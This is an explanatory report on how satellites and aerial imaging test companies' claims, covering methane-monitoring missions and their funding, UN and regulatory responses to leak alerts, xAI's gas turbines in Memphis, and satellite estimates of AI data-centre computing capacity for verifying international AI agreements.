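
The Environmental Defense Fund's satellite cost $88 million, according to *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark* (Webb, 2025). Its funders included Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the New Zealand government. The organisation called it the first satellite developed by an environmental nonprofit. It could measure any oil field without permission from the producers or their regulator.

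New Zealand spent about NZ$29 million (roughly US$17 million) on its part in MethaneSAT, according to *New Zealand's investment in MethaneSAT* (2025), published by the country's business ministry, MBIE. Only NZ$6 million of this went to the satellite project, for flight software and operating procedures. Another NZ$16 million paid for a control centre in New Zealand, and NZ$6 million paid for research on methane from farms. The government therefore helped fund a satellite that also measured its own country's farms, which it did 13 times. But the project's main purpose was to measure methane from oil and gas, and New Zealand had no control over that work.

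Operators lost contact with the MethaneSAT satellite on 20 June 2025, shortly before the University of Auckland was due to take over its operation. According to MethaneSAT's investigation, they tried nearly 400 times over 21 days to restore contact. Pictures taken from orbit showed the satellite intact but facing the wrong way. The investigators narrowed the failure to either the flight computer or the power system, but could not establish the cause.

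The project was more open about methane than about the satellite's problems. New Zealand's ministry had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the companies involved, and it blacked out large parts of the documents it released under the country's freedom of information law. US export rules also kept New Zealand's representatives out of detailed reviews of the contractors. Richard Easther, an astrophysicist at the University of Auckland, said the mission "kept pumping out upbeat comms" after major problems became apparent (RNZ, 2025).

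The ministry concluded that New Zealand could not have prevented the loss. That may be right, but the ministry was judging its own investment. *Professor urges probe into $30m MethaneSAT mission* (Rennie, 2026) reports that a physics professor called for the Auditor-General to investigate in January 2026.

The loss of the satellite ended new measurements, as a funder's withdrawal would have. The data already collected remained useful, and the global assessment and the Permian study both came out after the satellite failed. People had to apply for access during a public preview, but MethaneSAT said after the loss that the existing datasets would stay online for the foreseeable future. However, nobody can use the same instrument to check whether Permian emissions have fallen since.

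### Carbon Mapper and Planet

The company Planet Labs owns and operates the Tanager-1 satellite (Carbon Mapper, 2025), and the nonprofit Carbon Mapper pays for the right to use its images. Space Impulse values the contract, which runs until 2030, at $20 million. Philanthropists provided the initial money, according to Carbon Mapper's *Catalytic Philanthropic Investment Helps Make Methane and CO2 Data Public* (2024). California has since awarded Carbon Mapper a $95 million satellite data programme, with Planet as the main subcontractor (Oxford, 2025).

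By October 2026, Carbon Mapper had published 15,200 plumes from 5,400 sources, according to Pollution Online. The public gets Tanager's methane detections after 30 days, while Planet's paying subscribers get them within days of the satellite pass (Planet). A subscriber can repair a leak before the public sees it, but subscribing doesn't keep the leak off the public map.

Outsiders can check less of the underlying data. Tanager's full methane maps come out after a delay of weeks to months, according to a developers' guide from SpaceML. Anyone looking for plumes that Carbon Mapper left out has to wait for those maps. Researchers need the original images to repeat the whole calculation from the measured light. Planet provides some open samples and sells the rest.

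Carbon Mapper's licence is also weaker than Landsat's. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) allow journalists, campaign groups, regulators and companies to use the data free for non-commercial work that helps to reduce emissions. But Carbon Mapper may cancel anyone's licence at any time, without giving a reason. The user must then delete the data and may not give earlier work based on it to new recipients. If these terms apply to UCLA's rankings of the largest leaks, Carbon Mapper could stop UCLA from distributing them further. There is no sign that it has ever done this to anyone, and the clause may be only legal caution.

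In March 2026, Carbon Mapper announced a partnership with the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group of 12 companies that includes ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and Aramco. Carbon Mapper supplies public data and OGCI contacts local operators about leaks, according to OGCI (2026). The partners announced no payment to Carbon Mapper.

If the donors and California withdrew, Planet would still have its satellites and could keep selling methane data to operators, but the public might get no new data. Even with their support, public access after 2030 depends on another contract.

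### GHGSat

GHGSat, a Canadian company, sells measurements to the industries it measures. It reported 28,224 methane plumes in 127 countries for 2025, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *GHGSat investment backs Japan's satellite methane monitoring project* (2026). The public sees few of the details. Climate Investment's *GHGSat* describes a free map of monthly average methane in 2-kilometre squares, too coarse to show which of two neighbouring sites is leaking.

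Some of GHGSat's money comes from the oil industry. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative launched the investor Climate Investment in 2016 to manage a $1 billion fund. In 2018 Climate Investment, then called OGCI Climate Investments, led a $10 million funding round for GHGSat, which the oilfield services company Schlumberger joined. GHGSat's chief executive, Stéphane Germain, said at the time that the deal secured access to some of the world's largest customers (SpaceRef's *GHGSAT Raises US$10M in Financing*). Climate Investment put in more money in 2021, and again in 2026 alongside Mitsubishi Electric and the Japanese bank MUFG.

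ThePrint describes Climate Investment as independent of the oil companies whose group launched it. GHGSat has many other backers, including the government of Québec and Canada's state development bank. It had raised more than $126 million by one later funding round, so losing any one investor would probably not close it. If its industrial customers left, it would probably have to rely on governments.

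The best evidence on whether GHGSat's figures can be trusted comes from NASA, which bought some of the data and paid research teams to compare them with other measurements. *GHGSat Principal Investigator Evaluation Summary* (Worden, Nickeson and Policelli, 2024) found that GHGSat's emission estimates were consistent with those from aircraft, a tower and NASA's EMIT instrument. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the company biases its figures to please customers.

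The evaluators were less satisfied with GHGSat's stated sensitivity of 100 kilograms an hour. In the Permian Basin, GHGSat had a 50 percent chance of detecting a leak of about 250 to 300 kilograms an hour. They suspected that tests with known releases are too easy, partly because analysts know where to look for a plume, and thought other companies' claims probably had the same fault.

They also wanted a clearer account of how GHGSat outlines plumes and calculates release rates. When the EMIT scientists tried to apply GHGSat's approach to their own data, the results matched GHGSat's less closely than those from NASA's usual method did, and the scientists couldn't explain why.

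Few outsiders could repeat this evaluation. The basic licence for the data NASA bought covers US government staff, contractors and government-funded researchers, and NASA has to approve each request. Some of the data may carry broader licences, but a Brazilian journalist or a European campaign group isn't guaranteed access.

Customers also influence what the satellites can detect. In *We're the world's largest satellite operator tracking greenhouse gases* (Germain, 2026), the chief executive says the company could have given its next satellites finer resolution but chose greater sensitivity to small leaks because customers said that mattered most. Outsiders will also benefit from the greater sensitivity if they get the data. But finer resolution would have helped them identify which piece of equipment was leaking, which a site's operator can find out by sending someone to look.

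| Arrangement | Independent of the companies measured? | Independent of government? | Independent of its funder? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat and Copernicus | yes | no | no | full images, usually within days, to keep |
| INPE | yes | no | no | clearing maps and alerts |
| MethaneSAT | yes | largely | no | regional maps and plume lists, up to June 2025 |
| Carbon Mapper and Planet | partly, because Planet sells to operators | largely, though California is a major customer | partly, because it has several | plumes after 30 days, under a licence that can be cancelled |
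| GHGSat | no | largely | partly, because it has many customers and investors | coarse maps and summary figures |

### Cuts and additions in 2025 and 2026

For more than four years, Norway paid for satellite images of the tropics that were more detailed than those from Landsat or Sentinel-2. Its 2020 contract was worth up to 405 million kroner, about $43.5 million (Planet, 2020). Planet supplied monthly images with 5-metre pixels, which anyone could view on Global Forest Watch, a free mapping website. News outlets such as Mongabay and campaign groups such as Mighty Earth used the images.

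The programme's first phase ended on 23 January 2025. On 1 April the website removed both the old and the new images, according to Global Forest Watch's *Planet Imagery is No Longer Available on GFW* (2025). Norway had planned another phase, but a bidder successfully challenged the choice of supplier in court. NICFI's *Norway cancels procurement for Tropical Forest Satellite Data Program* (2025) announced the cancellation and said that Norway was still looking for a way to keep such images free.

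People who had downloaded the images could keep using them, because Planet had granted a perpetual licence. Carbon Mapper's users have no such protection.

The loss makes little difference for checks on large soy fields. But narrow logging roads and the removal of single trees are much harder to see in the free images that remain, because one Landsat pixel covers as much ground as 36 of Planet's. Before the programme ended, KSAT, the Norwegian company that ran it with Planet, pointed out that Europe did not plan to have its own high-resolution satellites in operation until 2032.

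In 2025, the White House proposed cutting NASA's Earth science budget by about half. The plan would have ended the Orbiting Carbon Observatory missions, which measure carbon dioxide, and scaled back the next generation of Landsat. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026. Even an unsuccessful proposal can do harm, because a satellite takes years to build and engineers may leave a project that could lose its funding.

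Japan launched GOSAT-GW, which measures methane and carbon dioxide over wide areas, in June 2025. Europe launched Sentinel-5, a successor to the instrument on Sentinel-5P, that August. These satellites can't replace Landsat, but they make regional methane measurements less dependent on any one government, since an American president could end only the American missions.

### Selling the data or publishing them

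Commercial operators argue that private warnings get leaks repaired and that data sales pay for satellites. GHGSat's fleet has grown to more than 16 satellites, while the Environmental Defense Fund lost its only one. A company may also be more willing to order measurements of its own sites if it can repair any leaks without bad publicity.

GHGSat (2024) credits its customers with avoiding more than 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2023, or about 0.2 million tonnes of methane at the usual 100-year conversion rate. The oil, gas and coal sites in the company's survey released an estimated 8.3 million tonnes of methane that year. Even if GHGSat's private warnings led to all the repairs behind the avoided emissions, they dealt with only a small part of the problem.

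Public data can also lead to repairs. Carbon Mapper says its notifications since 2025 have prevented emissions of 7.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the oil and gas sector. Both this figure and the earlier one come from organisations that want the credit, and they cover different periods and may use different conversion rates, so they don't show which approach works better. Carbon Mapper's figure does suggest that operators will act on warnings the public can see.

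Selling measurements also leaves gaps in coverage where nobody wants to buy them. Some of the countries with the largest methane emissions are less likely to pay for monitoring, according to paNOW. UCLA could include Turkmenistan in its rankings because Carbon Mapper had published data on the plumes there.

Private data have another weakness as a check on a company's claims, because a customer that finds a large leak at its own site can choose not to mention it. If the customer publishes only the clean images, readers can't tell how many other images it has. There is no evidence that anyone has paid GHGSat to suppress a result, and nobody needs to, because most results are private from the start.

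Open data remove that problem, but someone still has to pay for them. Norway's images cost at most about $10 million a year, and they disappeared from the public map within months of the contract's end. Governments could combine the two approaches by buying measurements from commercial fleets on condition that the public gets them, as California does. The public could then check the results only while the licence lasted, so a buyer should insist on a permanent one.

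## What happens after a satellite finds a leak or a clearing

Even if satellite data stay public, a company may not have to explain or repair a leak they show. A measurement that contradicts a company's figure works as a check only if someone has to respond to it. Under the Amazon soy pledge, traders had to refuse crops from listed farms and open their purchase records to auditors. But the senator who wrote to eight Permian producers about their methane could not make them reply.

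### The path of a UN methane alert

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), the largest test of what happens after detection, through its International Methane Emissions Observatory. MARS sends governments and companies free alerts about major releases. It uses data from more than 30 satellite instruments and has analysed over 1.3 million observations since 2023, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). Software flags likely plumes, and an analyst reviews each one before UNEP sends an alert.

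If an analyst confirms a large plume at a gas compressor station where satellites have found methane before, UNEP alerts the government's contact person, and the government decides what to do next. IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, written with the UN observatory, recommends a timetable. For the largest and most frequent releases, the government should assign an official within 24 hours, who should notify the likely operator within another 24. The operator then has 10 days to find the source, repair it or plan a repair, and report back. The official has 10 days to verify the operator's report and 8 more to record the case and inform UNEP. The whole process takes 30 days, or 60 or 90 for less urgent cases.

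UNEP can then use later satellite images to check whether the repair worked. For a leak that appeared on every earlier pass, one or two clear images without a plume are good evidence, but an intermittent leak requires far more images. If a site leaks 15 percent of the time and the satellite detects 90 percent of those leaks, there is a 48 percent chance that five clear images will show no plume even if nobody has repaired the equipment. It would take 21 clear images to bring that chance below 5 percent.

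The timetable is only advisory, so a government or company that ignores an alert doesn't break any rule of the system. For this reason, the IEA urges governments to give their officials legal power to demand answers and repairs.

In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. UNEP compares the benefit to taking half a million cars off the road each year. At the conversion rate UNEP has used for other repairs, that is about 25,000 tonnes of methane a year, or nearly 3 tonnes an hour. A leak that old was unlikely to stop by coincidence just after an alert, so this is one of the better examples of the alert system working.

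### Replies and repairs

UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). OGN News reported that the response rate rose sharply between 2024 and 2025, but it has barely changed since. The number of sources UNEP has confirmed as addressed has grown more steadily. The latest count, in Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions equivalent to taking 26 million cars* (2026), includes five sources added since June in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico.

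| Date | Alerts sent since the start | Response rate | Sources confirmed as addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 1% | 6 |
| October 2025 | over 3,500 | 12% | 25, in 10 countries |
| June 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40, in 10 countries |
| November 2026 | – | – | 46, in 13 countries |

A response means someone investigated the alert and sent information back to UNEP. An operator who replies that the release was planned and will happen again has therefore responded, while one who repairs the leak the same day without telling anyone has not. Some leaks also end before anyone reads the alert. The headline of Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) adds that most leaks "go unfixed", but the 13 percent figure can't show that because it measures replies.

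The response rate also counts sources instead of alerts. UNEP divides the number of sources it received a response about by the number it sent alerts about, over the previous 12 months, according to New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026). If a country receives 40 alerts about ten sources and responds about two of them, its rate is 20 percent. Because several alerts can concern the same source, dividing 46 repairs by 5,000 alerts does not give the share of leaks that operators have fixed.

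UNEP attributes unanswered leak alerts to technical barriers in some countries and a lack of priority in others. Response rates in Yemen, Argentina and Oman are at or near 100 percent, according to Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly*, so a country does not have to be rich to answer. UNEP also finds more repairs where response rates are higher, probably in part because it is more likely to hear about a repair from an operator who responds.

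### What an 80 percent response rate would take

UNEP wants to raise the response rate to 80 percent by 2030, with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies. Ten countries had reached that level by June 2026. The global rate would have to rise by about 15 percentage points a year to reach it, but it rose by one point between October 2025 and June 2026.

The global response rate depends mostly on the countries with the most leaks. Suppose UNEP sends alerts about 1,000 sources in a year. At 13 percent, it gets responses on about 130 of them, and it would need responses on about 800. If 300 of the sources were in countries that never reply, the rate could not exceed 70 percent even if everyone else answered. UNEP is also extending the alerts to coal mines and landfills and plans to add data from Carbon Mapper. Both changes will bring in operators who are new to the system, which could lower the rate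 at first.

Governments could also meet the target without reducing emissions, by sending prompt replies that promise nothing. The number of repairs that satellites confirm is therefore a better measure of success than the response rate.

UNEP's annual report of October 2026 covers a related programme in which companies report their own methane emissions. According to AAP's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026), 163 companies with 43 percent of the world's oil and gas production had joined, and they reported about 2.5 million tonnes of methane. That is far less than expected. Even if oil and gas account for only half of the IEA's 124 million tonnes from fossil fuels, companies with that much production would release about 27 million tonnes at the average rate. The members may be much cleaner than other companies, or their reports may leave out sites they own but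 don't run. UNEP could investigate by comparing members' reports with the alerts it has sent about their sites, and it already plans to promote the use of alert data among them.

### How much methane the repairs prevented

UNEP equates the action taken so far with removing 26 million cars from the road for a year. At its conversion rate, that is about 1.3 million tonnes of methane, or about 1 percent of a year's methane emissions from fossil fuels. This total may count what the sources emitted before they were repaired, rather than the emissions the repairs prevented, because in July UNRIC described an earlier total of 1.2 million tonnes as what the sources were estimated to "have emitted".

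How much methane the repairs kept out of the air depends on how long each leak would have continued without the alert. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* calls this the hardest part of methane measurement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Some operators may have been about to repair the leak anyway. UNEP could get a better estimate by comparing leaks it sent alerts about with similar leaks it had detected but not yet reported, and counting how many in each group had stopped after three months.

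The alerts have probably caused some repairs, as in Algeria. But most alerts get no reply when nobody is obliged to answer, even though UNEP sends the evidence free to people who could act on it. Three laws would require companies to answer, but in early December 2026 the main duties they place on those companies were all on hold or had not yet begun.

### The US super-emitter program

Under a 2024 US rule, EPA certifies third parties to report releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour at or near oil and gas sites. EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* requires a certified group to use an approved method, such as satellite or aircraft measurement, and to report the release within 15 days of detecting it. EPA checks the report for completeness and obvious errors, sends it to the owner or operator, and publishes it without the company's name.

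The company must begin an investigation within five days of EPA's notice and report its findings within 15. EPA then publishes the report with the company's name. If the company misses the deadline, EPA intends to publish the company name it reasonably believes is correct. Unlike under the UN system, a company can't avoid being named by staying silent.

Companies have to respond to reports of leaks, but they have to repair only the leaks that certain EPA standards cover. An operator could therefore confirm and explain a large release and lawfully leave the equipment as it is. A month or more can also pass between the satellite image and the company's report. If the release was brief, the company may by then have only its own records to explain what happened.

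In July 2025, less than 17 months after publishing the rule, EPA deferred the program until 22 January 2027. On 27 October 2026 it proposed abolishing the program. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), EPA cites legal concerns, questions whether the program is necessary, and argues that operators already get timely information about large leaks from other practices. Earlier that month, EPA (2026) had called the program ineffective.

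Little evidence supports that last claim. The program had hardly begun when EPA stopped it, and the fact sheet gives no figures on how many leaks operators found or repaired after a notice. The argument about other practices is stronger, since many operators pay for their own surveys, but they can keep the results private.

The public can comment until 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026). The deferral ends five weeks later. If EPA has neither abolished the program nor extended the deferral by then, companies will again have to answer notices.

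### The EU's methane rules for imported fuel

The European Union can't order a gas plant in another country to repair a leak, but it can set requirements for companies that import the gas. Its 2024 Methane Regulation will require importers of oil, gas and coal to show that producers monitor, report and verify their methane emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's own. That standard requires producers to measure emissions from individual equipment and from whole sites, and to have an independent verifier check the results.

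Most of this measurement needs the producer's cooperation. Proof that a producer follows the procedure is a process claim, so a producer could measure properly, report a high figure and still meet the requirement. Importers will later also have to report methane intensity, which is closer to a measure of outcomes. Outsiders could then compare the reported intensity with a satellite measurement of the same field. The regulation also provides for a satellite-based monitoring tool and a procedure for questioning governments outside the EU about very large releases.

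On 14 October 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying the methane import rules by one year, because conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices and threatened supplies (Xinhua, *EU proposes one-year delay to methane import rules*, 2026). The rules had already met strong opposition from industry and producer countries, according to CEPS's *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*. On 19 November negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a two-year delay instead.

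Under that deal, the start of importers' monitoring and reporting duties moves from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2029, and the start of methane-intensity reporting moves from 5 August 2028 to 5 August 2030 (The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026)). Importers have until May 2030 to show that contracts signed or renewed since 4 August 2024 meet the standard. The Parliament approved the deal by 341 votes to 224, but it still needed formal endorsement in late November (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026)).

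### The EU deforestation law

The European Union chose a rule on forest clearing that satellites can test more directly. Its 2023 deforestation law covers soy, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and wood, and many products made from them. The company that first places such goods on the EU market must declare the coordinates of every plot they came from. For most crops, a plot larger than 4 hectares needs a full outline, and a smaller one needs only a single point. Goods from a plot where forest was cleared after 31 December 2020 may not be sold.

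If a trader imports soy from 40 Brazilian fields, an official can lay the fields' outlines over a map of clearing since 2020, and one overlap is enough to contradict the declaration. A dishonest supplier could still grow soy on newly cleared land and declare an old field, but officials could catch some of this with the yield check that auditors could use under the soy pledge.

For cattle, the declaration must cover every establishment where the animals were kept, including those of indirect suppliers. Exporters can't do this reliably until the animals have ear tags.

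Under this law, national authorities must check a minimum share of companies each year. The minimum is 3 percent for goods from standard-risk countries, a group that has included Brazil since the Commission classified it in 2025. The maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of a company's annual turnover in the EU. Outsiders can also submit evidence of a violation, which the authorities must assess and normally respond to within 30 days.

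The law was supposed to apply from December 2024, but the EU postponed it twice, by a year each time. The second amendment, in December 2025, set the start at 30 December 2026 for large and medium companies and 30 June 2027 for most small ones. It also exempted companies further down the supply chain from filing their own declarations.

Outsiders will not be able to repeat the officials' check in full, because the law requires only anonymised data from the declarations to be made public. A campaign group that finds soy on newly cleared land can report the field, but it will need other evidence to show which company brought the crop to Europe.

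## What outsiders can see of AI companies' physical operations

AI companies need large buildings and a lot of electricity, and outsiders can photograph the buildings and power plants without permission. In Memphis, Tennessee, campaigners used such photographs to check what officials said about an AI company's gas turbines. This tested an environmental claim, not one about the safety of AI. Analysts also use satellite images to estimate how much computing a site can do, but computing capacity, unlike tonnes of methane, is not a measure of harm or benefit.

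### Counting gas turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced a data centre in Memphis, later named Colossus 1, to train its chatbot. Until the site had a grid connection, xAI powered its computers with gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. In August the county health department had no permits on file for the turbines. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

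The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that represents opponents of xAI's Memphis site, arranged a flight over it. Photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Mayor Paul Young, who had been in contact with xAI, replied that only 15 were on and the others were in storage. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were on, because a stored turbine can look the same as a running one. SELC then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat (Taipei Times, 2025).

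A turbine stays hot for a while after it stops, so a thermal image can overstate how many are running. But if the mayor's figure was right at the time of the flight, 18 turbines must have stopped shortly before the aircraft arrived, which is unlikely if they were in storage. The images therefore contradicted the mayor's figure, but not one from xAI, which did not answer ProPublica's questions about the number of turbines. In its permit application, xAI requested permission to run 15 turbines, which was not a count of those already running.

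In June 2025 SELC gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and says that xAI then removed all the turbines that lacked permits. The threat may have hastened the removal, but xAI also had another reason. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* says that the site now had 150 megawatts of grid power and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready. Half of 33 is close to the 15 that xAI had applied to keep.

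By then the dispute was about whether the turbines legally needed permits. Officials said an exemption let turbines run without one for up to 364 days, according to Fortune (2025). The health department approved the 15 turbines in July, and in December a local board dismissed SELC's appeal as moot. In January 2026, EPA said that even portable or temporary turbines need permits.

The same argument arose in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a power plant for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Neighbours complained about the noise in November 2025, and journalists' thermal drone images later showed more than a dozen turbines running without permits (Floodlight, *'A different set of rules'*). The state regulator had told xAI that the turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers and would stay less than a year. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that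 the turbines were exempt "mobile sources" and let the NAACP's lawsuit proceed (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Less than two weeks later, a state board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the plant (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

Attributing the pollution was easy at both sites because everyone knew whose turbines they were, but measuring it was harder. An image can show that a turbine is hot, but not how hard it is working or how well its pollution controls perform, so heat is only a proxy for nitrogen oxide emissions. According to the NAACP's complaint, Southaven's turbines, at least 27 of them, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which is an estimate of potential emissions rather than a measurement of actual ones.

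Satellites can measure nitrogen dioxide directly. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) cites a *TIME* report on a study that used NASA data and found a 3 percent rise in the gas after xAI arrived in Memphis. A rise that small is weak evidence against one company, because traffic, weather and other industry also affect the level.

### From cooling fans to computing capacity

A data centre's computing capacity is the maximum number of calculations its chips can perform per second. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Computing capacity is an input to building and running AI models. Measuring it does not show what those models do, just as counting a company's wells does not show how much they leak.

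The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual sites and explains how it makes them in its *Methodology*. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling equipment is the most useful for an estimate because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Building size is a poor guide because a warehouse can be just as large.

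From the type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans, a statistical model predicts how much heat each unit can remove. The analysts then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting. The server and IT overheads account for the memory, networking and other equipment that each chip needs. The site's computing capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each.

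At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Few estimates will be that close. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. The group's further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the researchers adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

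Misidentifying equipment can also ruin an estimate. The model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Permits and company statements provide a check on power estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of the power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and researchers settled on 147. Some of these sources are the companies' own, so that figure is only partly independent of them.

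### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

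The analysts judged that three of the four buildings were running. In some images the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite records one colour after another. Water vapour above the cooling towers was another sign. They estimated a December start for the fourth building.

Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment. The table shows the steps in the estimate, from cooling to computing capacity. The 225 megawatts is calculated from the published figures.

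| Step | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four buildings with dense cooling | 286 MW | satellite images and the cooling model |
| Three buildings already running | about 225 MW | moving fans, water vapour, finished construction |
| Allowing for empty racks | 170 MW | reported occupancy for the whole district |
| Number of chips | about 113,000 | estimated Huawei chip sales, with a four-month delay |
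| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's statements about chip performance |

The estimate includes 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 of an H100, which together make up about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining H100-equivalents come from 8,000 older, weaker chips.

The images support only the first two steps. Checking the chips would require entering the building or seeing Huawei's records. The choice of chip matters because one Nvidia B200 does the work of more than three 910Cs. This helps explain why the 90 percent range for the final figure is so wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

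The comparison with Colossus 2 still holds. Epoch AI lists that site at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 14 times the estimate for Horinger. If that figure is right, Horinger has about 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Totals for a whole country are much less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own building-by-building data to companies. Epoch AI's method is public, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the method lacks detailed instructions for analysing the images, which makes the estimates harder for others to repeat.

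### Claims that a capacity estimate can test

If a company announces a giant data centre, images can show whether it has cleared the land, finished the buildings and installed the cooling. They can also show delays. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the work would run late.

Images could also help enforce a limit on each site's computing capacity. If an agreement set the cap at 100,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would have about 11 times the permitted amount, and no plausible error in the estimate would bring it under the cap. The estimate for Horinger is 81,000, but its range extends well above the cap, so an inspector would have to go inside to determine whether the site complied.

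Neither kind of check reveals what a company trains at the site or how the resulting model behaves. Moving fans show that a building is in use but not for what purpose, since a company can use the same chips to train a new model one month and answer users' questions the next.

A company that uses a data center may not own it. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. Rental contracts are often secret, so even outsiders who measured the whole site correctly could not tell how much of it each company uses. They have the same difficulty with a pipeline that carries gas from several producers.

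### Satellites in proposals to verify AI agreements

Researchers have proposed using satellites to check whether countries keep international agreements on AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes satellites among "national technical means", the methods a country can use to monitor others without their cooperation. Visible and infrared images could reveal data centres that a country had not declared. An agreement could make this easier by banning interference with the satellites, as the START nuclear arms treaties did. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what countries say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

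Wasil and colleagues also propose monitoring electricity use, because more computing uses more energy. A country could obtain another's grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. They add that detecting small violations may require more precise measurements.

The turbines in Memphis and Southaven show a weakness in this plan, because electricity that a site generates for itself may not appear in grid data. Thermal images can help detect this generation, since turbines that produce hundreds of megawatts are hard to hide.

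*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) rates satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year. But it warns that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and might not even distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. It suggests looking for cooling equipment, and for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. The contrast between Horinger's zones suggests that cooling can distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones better than the paper implies, though nobody outside Huawei has confirmed what those buildings contain.

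*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite and aerial images as one of several ways to find hidden data centres, most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. It also proposes using suppliers' records, tamper-evident cameras, and checks of a building's design for secret rooms, all of which need cooperation from a government or a company. Data centres under water, or otherwise well hidden, would be difficult to find.

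In these proposals, a satellite image gives inspectors a reason to visit a site, and the visit provides most of the proof. An agreement would have to give inspectors the right to enter.

### Small sites and better training methods

A company that wanted to avoid attention or stay under a per-site power cap could spread its computing over many sites. Ten 90-megawatt sites would each comply with a 100-megawatt limit but total 900 megawatts. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but a company could also give each site separate work.

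Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in places the group has not tried to cover, and it acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, so a site's absence from the database is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centres, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

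Better chips weaken any limit expressed in megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites grows by about 40 percent a year. A company could stay within a fixed power limit and still do nearly twice as much computing after two years.

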